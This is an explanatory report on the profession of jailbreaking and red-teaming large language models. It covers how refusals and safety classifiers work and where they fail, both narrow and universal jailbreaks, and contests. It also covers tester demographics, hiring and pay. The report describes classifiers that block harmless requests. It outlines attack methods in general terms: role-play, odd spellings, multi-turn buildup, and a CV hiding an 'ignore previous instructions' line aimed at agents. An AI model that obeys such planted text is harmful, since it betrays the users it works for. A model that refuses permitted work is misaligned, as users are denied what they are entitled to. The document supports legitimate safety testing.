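# Professional jailbreaking of large language models: who does it, how they are hired and what the job involves

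## What a jailbreak is and why developers pay people to find one

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers, the companies that train and release the models, set safety rules that forbid certain outputs, such as working malware or help with a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is an input, or a whole conversation, that gets a model to produce what those rules forbid. Jailbreaks are useful to criminals, and Russian cybercriminals have already used them, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Developers therefore pay people to attack their models first and report what works. This is called red-teaming, structured testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find a system's flaws.

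### How a chat model comes to refuse

A model fresh from its first round of training has no safety rules. The developer has trained it on an enormous quantity of text, and it continues whatever text it receives in a likely way. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre by David C, a technical director there, explains that inside the model there is only ever the "next token" (a token is a word or a piece of one). Such a model may continue a dangerous question with a dangerous answer as readily as it continues a recipe.

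Next, in safety training, the developer trains the model further on examples in which the right response to a harmful request is a refusal. This changes the model's internal numbers until refusal becomes the likely response to similar requests. Refusal is thus a tendency learned from examples, not a rule written in code, and it competes with the tendency to follow the user's instructions, which the developer has trained just as deliberately. As Kumari describes in *Explained*, jailbreaks exploit the conflict between these two aims, for example by recasting a forbidden request as role-play, hiding it behind odd spellings, or building up to it over several harmless-looking exchanges.

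Safety training doesn't stop all forbidden content, so some developers add classifiers, separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block what isn't allowed. The method in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts from a "constitution", a list of principles that defines allowed and disallowed classes of content. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has Claude write large numbers of sample prompts and answers for each class, then varies them by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The classifiers train on this material and on harmless queries supplied by a contractor, which teach them not to block ordinary requests. In Anthropic's own automated test, 86% of jailbreak prompts succeeded against the model without classifiers and 4.4% against the model with them.

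A classifier is still a trained model, though, and its developer has to choose how strict to make it. In cybersecurity, for example, a defender and an attacker may send identical requests to scan code for weaknesses. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, into four categories: prohibited use, high-risk "dual use", low-risk "dual use" and benign use. It then adds a "safety margin" by requiring a request to look very clearly safe to get through, so it blocks many requests it would prefer to allow. Widening the margin lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones.

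Developers also limit who gets access, monitor conversations and ban abusive accounts. Neither the trained refusals nor the classifiers are exact rules that an engineer could check line by line, so someone has to attack them to find out whether they work.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

The word "jailbreak" comes from iPhone owners who "jailbroke" their devices to get around Apple's restrictions and install their own apps (Metz, 2023, *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*). Apart from what it yields, the most important property of a language model jailbreak is its breadth. A narrow jailbreak works for one forbidden request or a small family of them, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range. Universal jailbreaks are more useful to an attacker because serious harm tends to take several steps, and a broad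 technique is more likely to cover them all.

There is no settled standard for how widely a jailbreak must work to count as universal. In its 2025 tests, Anthropic required detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a zero-to-three scale for cyber jailbreaks. Its top score goes to a technique that works, without specific redesign, in at least two entirely unrelated categories of attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. A technique that succeeded on eight questions out of ten would meet FAR.AI's threshold but not Anthropic's, so any claim that testers found "no universal jailbreak" should state the definition used.

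Defenders have done poorly so far, but results vary widely between models. The UK government's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had examined by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each. The estimate was under $300 for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the attacks found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. FAR.AI cautioned that this did not prove the two models safe, and in August AI Frontiers reported a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

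Indirect prompt injection is a related attack in which someone other than the user hides instructions in content that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or a document, to hijack the agent. David C gives a mild example in which a recruiter asks a model to score CVs against a job description. One candidate, who has no access to the recruiter's system, has put hidden text in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

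### Why a jailbreak is harder to fix than a bug

Programmers can usually trace an ordinary software flaw to a specific place in the code. The standard comparison is SQL injection, a flaw nearly thirty years old in which an attacker types a database command into a form field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers fix it by rewriting the query so that the database engine treats whatever arrives in that field as data and can never execute it. This works because a database handles data and commands differently.

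A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens and does not separate them. A filter that blocks one tell-tale phrase helps little, because an attacker can rephrase it in endless ways. David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, only make it rarer and less damaging. His argument concerns injection, but jailbreaks look no easier to eliminate. The person typing a jailbreak is a user whose instructions the model is supposed to follow, so even perfectly separating instructions from data would not prevent jailbreaks.

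Claude Fable 5 is an example of how a developer patches a model after a jailbreak. Three days after the model's launch on 9 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on it because researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut the model off for everyone until 1 July. Its fix left the core model unchanged. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), the company added a classifier that detects prompts linked to the reported technique, blocks them and sends the request to an older model. Anthropic said this blocked the technique in over 99% of test cases. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during everyday coding.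 The fix was less complete and more disruptive to users than a good patch for an ordinary software bug.

Anthropic and the White House never agreed on how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a technique that had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible for any model at present. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's chief executive of refusing either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model.

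Developers can make their models harder to jailbreak. Every weakness in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* belonged to a known class of attack that some developer already defends against. The AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique, but needed more than 7 hours to devise a new one for the second. This forty-fold gain is probably close to the best case, because it comes from one pair of systems in biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. The institute also found almost no correlation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Robustness seems to depend mostly on how much effort a developer puts into building and testing its defences, which is why it makes sense to pay testers. They cannot prove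 a model unbreakable, but their work can make the next break slower and more expensive. The developer has to pay for that work again with each new model.

### Testing safeguards and testing capabilities

The term "red team" comes from military war games, in which the red team played the enemy and the blue team defended. According to WTOP (2026), the US military helped to popularise the method during the Cold War as a way to expose weaknesses in its own plans. Computer security borrowed the term, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a red team as a group authorised to simulate attacks on an organisation's systems. The authorisation is important because a tester and a criminal may type exactly the same words.

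People often use "red-teaming" for any adversarial-looking test of an AI model, which conflates testing whether an outsider can get past the safeguards with testing what the model could do for that outsider without them. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI uses the term only for stress-testing specific safeguards, and calls one way of studying capability "subject-matter expert probing". Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer any request, including harmful ones, so they didn't need to jailbreak it. The specialists worked through biological scenarios they had devised themselves and scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

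A developer needs both answers because either alone can mislead. A model that complies with a forbidden request may still give an answer that is wrong or that a novice could not use, a caveat the AI Security Institute attaches to its own jailbreak results. The same problem arose in the Fable 5 affair. Amazon's researchers had got past a safeguard, but The Decoder reports that when Anthropic and the government investigated, every model they tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration exploit. In practice, the two kinds of test overlap more than OpenAI's vocabulary suggests. OpenAI also asks its probing experts about the "associated safeguards", and it has had outside organisations test models both with and without protections.

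### From hobby to paid work, 2022–2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, hardly anyone had the job of breaking chatbots. Users immediately began posting screenshots of jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit. Anyone who could write a sentence could try, whereas attacking earlier machine-learning systems had taken technical skill. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 of the most active jailbreakers in December 2022 and January 2023. Some worked at Microsoft or Google, one tested computer networks for a living, and another did inventory at a weed farm. They did it more out of curiosity and for fun than for money, though some also worried about the harm the models might do. Formal red teams for language models "barely existed" at the time, and developers consulted collections of jailbreaks that a few prolific hobbyists had put online.

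The best-known collection was Jailbreak Chat, which Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, set up in early 2023. Visitors could submit prompts, try other people's and vote them up or down. Albert told Metz that getting a forbidden answer felt like unlocking the next level of a video game. Researchers soon began using the site too. Inie and colleagues describe a study in which Liu and others sorted 78 of its prompts into ten patterns and found that the prompts could consistently evade ChatGPT's restrictions in 40 scenarios. However, the prompts quickly became less effective. One role-play prompt that had worked on the original model behind ChatGPT worked only occasionally on GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March.

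OpenAI said it encouraged people to push the limits of its models, but it also warned, suspended or banned users who persisted. Rumman Chowdhury, who had earlier run Twitter's AI ethics team, described a "scattershot approach" to fixing flaws, in which someone found a flaw, it went viral, and the developer might fix it if it was serious enough or the finder was influential enough (O'Brien, 2023, *White House is working with hackers to ‘jailbreak’ ChatGPT’s safeguards*). That spring Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that the company was considering a bounty programme, which would pay for individual findings, or a network of red-teamers.

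Chowdhury was by then helping to organise a much larger public contest, held in August 2023 at DEF CON, the hacker convention in Las Vegas. It grew out of a workshop for community college students that March, which had caught the attention of US officials. Eight developers supplied models, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The organisers' announcement, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, counts 2,244 people and 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations, slightly fewer messages than the headline figure. Each participant had 50 minutes to attempt as many of 21 challenges as possible. Many of these were not jailbreaks in the strict sense. One was to make the model get a sum wrong, and another was to make it say that an invented ocean or mountain range was real. Judges awarded points, and the top three players each won a graphics card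 worth about $4,500.

The contest tested safeguards broadly but not deeply, with around nine messages per conversation, and mattered more as a precedent. Mislove (2023), writing for the White House, called it the first public event of its kind and linked it to the voluntary commitments that AI companies had just made, which included security testing by independent experts. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, was less enthusiastic, saying the contest had both exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems and suggested that building a red-teaming industry would not be easy.

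Jailbreaking became an industry anyway. In September 2023 OpenAI opened its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of outside testers. At the next DEF CON contest, in 2024, participants practised reporting flaws in a single model instead of hunting for one-off prompts, according to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University. Anthropic said that before it released Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards.

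## Who the testers are

The people paid to jailbreak language models range from salaried engineers to crowdworkers who attack a chatbot for half an hour. The public knows little about most of them. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) describes the main groups, based on general knowledge of the field and not on a survey. Gillespie, Shaw and their two co-authors all work for Microsoft, which has its own red teams. The groups overlap, since someone with a day job in security may also enter prize contests or join a private campaign (a round of red-teaming limited to one model, product or kind of harm).

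### Staff, experts, firms and governments

Developers start with their own staff, who understand how the models work and can attack them before outsiders get access. These employees have secure jobs, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that they may not be free to refuse an assignment and that non-disclosure agreements can stop them from raising concerns publicly. Many have little training in languages, law, history or ethics, so they may miss harms that someone with a different background would notice.

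In-house teams test capabilities as well as safeguards. Fortune's *Anthropic red team pushes AI models into the danger zone* (2025) describes a talk in which a researcher showed that Claude had outperformed many human competitors in hacking contests. Claude also failed in odd ways, such as inventing "flags", the secret codes that competitors must steal to prove a hack.

Outside experts usually join for a single campaign. OpenAI called on more than 50 of them before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, mostly from cybersecurity and from "trust and safety", the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. An expert can tell whether a forbidden answer would work, which most testers can't. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem among the ordinary workers Anthropic hired to attack its early models. Some asked for instructions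 for making bombs or drugs, and Anthropic did not know whether they had the expertise to judge the replies.

Freelance jailbreakers compete for prizes, take contracts or do both. Some are minor celebrities. The host of Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a 2026 podcast episode, says he has interviewed one called Pliny and still doesn't know Pliny's real name. Many freelancers use the Arena, an online platform where people compete for prize money by breaking AI models. Gray Swan, which runs the Arena, also runs private arenas for developers. Kahn (2026) writes in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the private arenas sometimes use models without safeguards, and that their participants are vetted and sign non-disclosure agreements.

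Gray Swan is the best documented of the specialist firms. Carnegie Mellon professors Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter founded it in 2023. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, according to *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a profile in Forbes' Bosnian edition. Fredrikson told Latent Space that developers come to the firm for two things they don't get in-house: its community of human testers and its automated red-teaming, in which specially trained models write the attacks. Gray Swan is an outside firm but not a wholly independent one, because Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI, a customer, and on the board's safety and security committee.

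Other firms serve companies that can't afford their own red team. Gillespie and colleagues list Mindgard among several "boutique" suppliers in this market. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the Berkeley nonprofit FAR.AI, ranked leading developers' models from least to most secure and named the weakest, which a contractor would find awkward to do.

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, do similar work. They can compare models from different companies and have no product of their own to sell. They also help judge other people's findings, as both did for a Gray Swan contest in spring 2025, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Gray Swan (2025) said the US institute would assess submissions on agent failures, misuse and "over-refusals", in which a model turns down a harmless request.

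The least visible testers are the hourly and piece-rate workers, often overseas, whom developers reach through data vendors. They do a large volume of testing and react to a model more as ordinary users would. They spend much of their time judging conversations rather than attacking the model. In *STAR* (2024), a Google DeepMind project, paid participants spent 1,614 hours on red-teaming and 1,622 hours on annotation, which means reading and labelling the resulting conversations. Gillespie and colleagues worry about this group most, because outsourcing makes the workers hard to trace and their labour protections hard to enforce.

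### The hobbyists of 2022

*Summon a Demon and Bind it* gives the most detailed early account of individual testers, based on interviews. Inie and colleagues began with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. They stopped after 28 interviews because new ones had begun to add little. The scene was small, and one participant thought that "at most like a dozen people" were really active on Twitter.

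The 28 interviewees included an artist, a game designer and a startup founder, but many were researchers or worked in software. Half had a postgraduate degree, and eight of those had a doctorate. Nearly all were men. The interviewers had approached twelve practitioners who were not men, but only four agreed to talk.

The testers had other motives besides curiosity and fun. Some made art out of the strange outputs. Some liked the attention, and one had written a joke prompt that 100,000 people saw on Twitter. One wanted to show the public that OpenAI did not have its models under control. A few already worked on professional red teams, and another said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." Those who worried about harm disagreed about which harms were serious. One doubted that it mattered whether a chatbot said racist things and cared instead about whether a developer could prevent any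 behavior at all in its model.

The study predates most formal red teams, which limits its value as evidence about today's testers. It describes people willing to attack a model without pay, who may differ from those who do it under contract. The sample also favours people who posted in public. All the participants described their intentions as harmless, but the researchers concede that nobody was likely to confess to a crime. One interviewee later joined the team that analysed the interviews, so the account is partly an insider's. The study is still useful for its catalogue of techniques and for showing where the profession's first recruits came from.

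### Anthropic's hired crowd

Ganguli and colleagues studied a very different group, 324 crowdworkers in the United States whom Anthropic hired before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic hired 307 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through the freelance site Upwork. Each worker held short conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it "behave badly". After every turn the assistant offered two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. The workers did not know which of several models they were talking to. Together they produced 38,961 attacks.

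Of the 115 workers who filled in Anthropic's demographic survey, 60 were women and 54 were men. The group was 82% white and 9% Black. None was under 25, and about two thirds had a college degree, twice the share in the US population. These workers were very different from the young, mostly male circle on Twitter, and they were not typical of paid testers either. The participants in *STAR*, also all US residents, were 55% white and 24% Black.

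Around 50 people produced about 80% of the attacks, roughly 600 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. These are counts of attempts, so some of the busiest workers may not have been good at the job. Anthropic paid by the set of conversations, and some workers found they could reuse a template, changing a word or two each time.

To measure skill separately, Ganguli and colleagues used a model trained on the workers' own choices to score how harmful the assistant's replies were. They then estimated how far each worker could push the assistant towards a harmful reply, and found that some were much better at this than others. They could not link skill to age, education or anything else in the survey because they had collected the data anonymously.

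Even a crowd of this size missed some kinds of attack. In 2022, Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found that they could get harmful output by asking the model to play a malevolent character. The crowd's 38,961 attacks included no examples of this, and nobody in the crowd tried to misuse the model's ability to write code. Gray Swan's sales page, *Test Safety at Scale*, promises developers that its testers will find vulnerabilities "your internal team can't". A large and motivated community may well do so, but internal staff can also find vulnerabilities that a crowd misses.

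The study is now dated. Its largest model had 52 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the workers were amateurs, and role-play has since become one of the first things any jailbreaker tries. But testers' skill is still uneven. In September 2025 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, and Hack The Box, a hacking-practice site, held a ten-day contest with 11 challenges. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered and 217 took an active part. The differences between testers showed more clearly on hard targets. About 98% of the active players solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence.

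### Whether a tester needs a technical background

Gray Swan tells newcomers that they don't need to code like professionals and that some of its best testers "started with zero formal background". It mentions writers, lawyers and students. This comes from a recruiting notice, so it is worth checking against people whose careers are on record.

The best evidence that someone with no job in computing can excel at jailbreaking, at least when the targets are mostly chatbots, is a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson told Kahn that this man was the top performer on the original Arena and "just happened to be good" at tricking models. He is very probably Wyatt Walls, an Australian attorney whom Kolter praises on the Latent Space podcast, although neither source makes the connection. Kolter says that when a new model comes out, he often reads Walls's posts to learn what is interesting about it. Legal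 training may be relevant, though. Lawyers look for gaps in rules and argue about what words cover, and both skills seem useful against a model that has learned its rules from examples.

Joey Melo took a more conventional route. He worked at Bulletproof and then Packetlabs as a penetration tester, someone companies hire to break into their computer systems and report how they did it. He taught himself about AI on the side, unpaid. In March 2025 a security company called Pangea launched an AI hacking competition, which Melo entered mainly to learn. According to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations*, he spent the whole month on it, researching whenever he got stuck, and won every level. Pangea hired him in June as an AI red team specialist. CrowdStrike, a much larger security firm, bought Pangea later that year, and Melo is now a principal security researcher there. He says the knowledge and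 "mindset" from his years of penetration testing helped him a great deal.

Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the video game company Blizzard Entertainment, jailbreaks models part-time. Forbes reports that he started for fun, partly because he had never had much faith in AI and liked to watch the models fail. In almost a year, he took on more than 1,000 Arena challenges. He began to take the work more seriously as he learned how people were using AI to cause harm.

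Two of these three testers were security professionals before they attacked a language model, but three people are too few to generalise from, especially when journalists and a company's founders picked them out for being good. Practice seems to matter more than a degree. In a larger study of 92 people by Yu and others, summarised by Inie and colleagues, participants without computing training or expertise in language models could jailbreak the models effectively, but those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to succeed more often. Kolter similarly says that the top competitors in the Arena are often people who "do this a lot".

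Some contests also reward skills other than writing clever prompts. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* is one winner's account of the 2024 contest. The winner did well by challenging the model card, the document in which a developer states what its model can do and how it was tested. According to the card, the model could give advice. The winner remembered a lawyer who had got into trouble after using ChatGPT for legal research, and so tried to get the model to produce legal falsehoods. This took careful reading and a sense of how bad advice hurts people, but little technical skill.

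The claim holds up fairly well for who can start writing text-only jailbreaks, but less well for who gets hired. Its best example also comes from a period when models were easier to jailbreak.

### A smaller pool for harder targets

In October 2026 Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people were both able and willing to red-team leading models because the systems being tested had changed. When the Arena opened in September 2024, contestants typed messages to a chatbot and read its replies. They broke the weakest models within minutes, and clever testers could usually break even the strongest within about a day.

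The target is now usually an agent, a model that browses the web, reads files and takes actions for its user. To hijack one by indirect prompt injection, a tester has to work out what the agent will read during its task and plant instructions there, for example in a web page or an image on a forum, that are effective enough to divert it from what its user asked for. The attack succeeds when the agent takes a forbidden action, so the tester also has to understand the tools the agent can use. Setting up the test environment and the attack takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, so testers whose only skill is persuasive conversation can do less.

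The models have also become harder to break. Melo, who works for a different company, told SecurityWeek that jailbreaking had become "a lot more difficult" over two years and that simple commands no longer work. Someone who took up jailbreaking for fun may lose interest when a success takes weeks instead of minutes.

Public headcounts neither confirm nor refute Fredrikson's claim. Gray Swan counted 631 participants in its first contest, in autumn 2024, which targeted 25 chat models. Nearly 2,000 people entered its contest of March and April 2025, which targeted agents, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. They launched 1.8 million attacks, and more than 62,000, about 3%, succeeded. A later contest devoted to indirect prompt injection drew 464 people, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. The fall from 2,000 to 464 fits Fredrikson's account,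 but the earlier rise does not, unless the difficulty lies mainly in planting instructions for agents rather than in attacking agents generally. The contests also differed in format, so the totals are not strictly comparable.

Membership figures are even less help, because they don't show how many members could break a current agent. Fredrikson puts the Arena's community at about 15,000, based on participation in its channel on Discord, a chat service. He says the number has not fallen, but only because Gray Swan has worked hard to keep people engaged. He also told Latent Space that not all members take part in every competition. On its sales page, the company claims more than 23,000.

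Fredrikson has a commercial interest in the subject. He made the remark while promoting a relaunched Arena with beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route into paid work for the best performers. Gray Swan depends on a steady supply of testers. By June 2025 it had hired more than ten contractors and several full-time employees from Arena participants, according to Gray Swan (2025). The company also uses the attacks that people submit to train Shade, its automated attacker, and Cygnal, a product that monitors AI models and blocks harmful behaviour. A shortage of skilled people makes Gray Swan's existing community more valuable to developers and gives them a reason to buy its automated service too.

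His admission that the crowd would be shrinking without constant effort is more believable, though, because a company that sells access to a large crowd gains little by saying so. His assurance that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become "pretty competent" without years of experience is more doubtful. He may be right, but he needs new recruits to believe it, and breaking the best-defended agents takes more skill than that.

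## How testers are recruited, contracted and paid

Someone who wants to jailbreak models for a living can join a developer's staff, advise a developer as an outside expert, contract by the hour, work for a specialist firm, or do well in a contest, which may lead to a job offer. In 2026 adverts, pay ranged from $35 an hour for part-time contract work to $405,000 a year for an engineer at Anthropic. Actual earnings can differ from advertised pay, most of all for hourly contractors, whose income depends on how many hours of work are available.

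### Salaried posts at developers

OpenAI advertised two red-team posts in 2026. One of them, *Red Team Specialist*, is a cybersecurity job in San Francisco or Seattle that pays $198,000 to $320,000 a year plus equity. The specialist tests what OpenAI's models can do for real attackers and whether the safeguards still work as the attackers' techniques improve. The job combines capability testing with safeguard testing, which OpenAI tries to distinguish in its own terminology.

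Much of the work is engineering. The specialist designs evaluations that measure whether a model refuses when it should, whether it refuses harmless requests, and how well it resists jailbreaks. The specialist then builds software to run these evaluations repeatedly across models and products. The job also includes hands-on testing, attempts to hijack agents, and some work on OpenAI's bounty programme when a report needs cybersecurity expertise. The specialist must also judge whether a successful attack matters, given how reliable it is and what an attacker could already get elsewhere. Anthropic and the White House disagreed about a similar question in the Fable 5 affair.

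OpenAI wants deep experience in either cybersecurity or model evaluation and a working knowledge of the other. Candidates must be able to write code, but OpenAI doesn't specify a degree, a number of years of experience or a record of successful jailbreaks.

OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* post is more senior, requiring at least eight years of technical experience in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The pay is $158,400 to $320,000 plus equity. The specialist does more managing than testing. They decide which biological scenarios a campaign should cover, check the quality of the reports and look for outside experts to bring in. They also run OpenAI's biology bounty and do the final biological risk review before the company makes an award. The candidate needs only enough technical knowledge to work with engineers. The starting salary is lower than for the cyber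 post even though this job demands more experience, possibly because OpenAI will take remote candidates from anywhere in the US only for the biosafety post.

Anthropic pays more than OpenAI and asks candidates for more proof of their skill. *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026), which Anthropic first published in July, lists a salary of $320,000 to $405,000, starting at the top of both of OpenAI's ranges. Candidates need experience in jailbreaking models and in conventional security testing, as well as "a public body of work", such as blog posts, bounty reports or CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws). The engineer attacks Anthropic's products as well as its models, for example by simulating payment fraud or a criminal who controls many accounts at once.

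An earlier version of Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026), from March, listed a pay range of $300,000 to $320,000. Anthropic may have raised the pay between March and July, or it may have been looking for someone more senior in July.

The demand for public work can put some experienced testers at a disadvantage to hobbyists with good blogs, because someone who has spent years on confidential campaigns may have nothing they can show. This demand also helps explain why people enter contests that pay most of them little or nothing.

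### Expert networks

Before OpenAI had a standing pool of outside experts, it recruited them for one model at a time. For *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the people who had tested GPT-4 for the company in 2022. They included a chemical engineering professor, a community college English teacher and a lawyer from Nairobi, who was the only African tester. Each expert spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and OpenAI paid most of the interviewees about $100 an hour.

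OpenAI opened its Red Teaming Network in September 2023 to replace this one-off recruitment. It listed 26 fields of interest, including chemistry, cybersecurity, anthropology, finance and child safety. Applicants had to have expertise in a relevant field and no conflicts of interest, but they didn't need technical ability or experience with language models. OpenAI also looked for people from different countries who spoke more than one language, whereas the GPT-4 testers had come largely from the US and Europe.

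Joining the network did not guarantee work, as OpenAI would contact members only when a project suited their expertise. It told applicants that even five hours in a year would be useful. It paid members for their time on projects but did not publish a rate. At the $100 an hour it had paid for GPT-4, five hours would come to $500, so this was an occasional sideline for people with other jobs.

Members tested under non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI warned them that their involvement might have to stay confidential indefinitely. They could still publish their other research. OpenAI closed applications on 1 December 2023 and said it would consider reopening them later. It now seems to find at least some of its outside experts by invitation, since the specialist's duties in the biosafety advert include identifying them and building an "expert researcher pipeline".

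### Hourly contracting

Vendors and staffing platforms recruit most hourly contractors and assign them to developers' projects. Rates vary a lot, even on one platform. In January, Claru advertised a part-time job for testers in the US, *AI Safety Red Teamer* (2026), at $35 to $45 an hour. In July, it advertised *LLM Jailbreak Red Teamer* (2026) at $55 to $100 an hour. The July job is for testers who already know the published jailbreak techniques, which may explain some of the gap.

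According to the estimate given with the January job, most of its testers worked three to five sessions a week of three to four hours each, which would bring in between $315 and $900 a week before tax. For the July job, Claru says the tester receives a target model, a list of harm categories and a goal for the session, so a new recruit doesn't have to decide what to attack.

Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals for AI developers, has advertised similar work at several rates:

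- $70 to $84 an hour in Mercor's *AI Safety Red Teamer*, for people in the US or Europe with a degree and at least five years of relevant experience
- $50 to $111 in Mercor's *AI Red Team Specialist*, for people in the US, the UK or Canada
- $48 to $62 in Mercor's *information technology (IT) analyst* (2026), an August listing on the Canadian government's job site that is really for AI safety experts who speak English and Swedish

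Trajectory Labs, a startup that works for leading developers, offered $50 to $80 an hour in its job ad *AI Red Teamer (Contract)*, which had a deadline in November 2025. The job was to test a developer's unreleased product.

Most of these rates fall between $50 and $100 an hour. OpenAI was paying many of its GPT-4 testers about $100 an hour in 2022, so there is little sign that hourly pay has risen since. The comparison is rough because OpenAI had picked those testers for their expertise. The bottom of OpenAI's current cyber salary range is equivalent to about $95 an hour over a 2,080-hour year. A well-paid contractor can match that hourly rate but has no guarantee of a full year's work and gets no equity.

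Job boards often make the pay look better than it is. The headline of Mercor's *AI Security Analyst* (March 2026) gives only the top rate of $111 an hour, although the range underneath starts at $50. *AI Red-Teamer*, a contractor role advertised by the recruitment firm Crossing Hurdles, appears with an annual figure of $230,880, which is $111 times 2,080 hours. Mercor's *Red Team Specialist* pays $56 an hour, which is listed as a "salary" of $116,480 by the same calculation. That job is part-time, and someone who worked the minimum of 20 hours a week all year would earn about half as much.

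The worst example is Mercor's *AI Safety Red Teamer (Train AI Models Part Time!)*, which the job board hackajob lists at up to $400,000 a year. Its text matches the advert offering $70 to $84 an hour. At the top rate, a tester would have to work more than 90 hours a week, every week of the year, to earn $400,000.

The selection process can be quick and impersonal. Crossing Hurdles says an application takes about 20 minutes, including a 15-minute interview with an AI based on the candidate's CV. Mercor also uses AI interviews, and passing one may not lead to a job. The closed listing for Mercor's *AI Red-Teamer* directed applicants to a "talent network" for data analysts. People who join the network do not get an acceptance or a rejection. Mercor contacts them if a suitable project comes up, which it says can take from a week to several months. It does not tell them the client, the hours or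 the rate until then.

According to *AI Red Teamer*, a later advert from Trajectory Labs, applicants fill in a short form, play a game in which they have to jailbreak a leading model, and then have a 30-minute interview with the founders. The company previously treated successful jailbreaks of leading models as a strong advantage, but now lists them as essential, along with basic programming.

Mercor hires testers as independent contractors, pays them weekly, and can shorten a project or end it early. Its contracts also forbid them to use language models at work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* describes how this rule came up in a dispute over people who rate ChatGPT's answers, but Mercor's statement was about its contracts in general. If the rule also applies to red-teaming, contractors can't use models to help them write attacks,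 although OpenAI and Anthropic both want their salaried testers to automate as much as they can.

### Specialist firms and contests

A specialist firm offers steadier work than a staffing platform. Gray Swan's job listing *Red Team Engineer* gives a salary of $110,000 to $185,000 plus a bonus and equity, although another copy of the listing puts the top of the range at $290,000. The company asks for at least a year of experience in AI red-teaming or related security research. Its engineers attack models for private clients and design the challenges for the Arena. They also verify contestants' claimed breaks, build tools to detect cheating and help distribute prizes.

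Hiring at Gray Swan takes longer than at Mercor. Candidates have a call with a recruiter, a technical or managerial interview, a practical assessment, and an interview about experience and culture. Gray Swan then contacts three to five referees.

Another specialist firm, 10a Labs, offers $100,000 to $120,000 in its job posting *AI Red Teamer* for people with two to five years of experience who can use standard security tools. On these figures, specialist firms usually pay less than developers. They also accept people earlier in their careers, so someone could reasonably start at one and move to a developer later.

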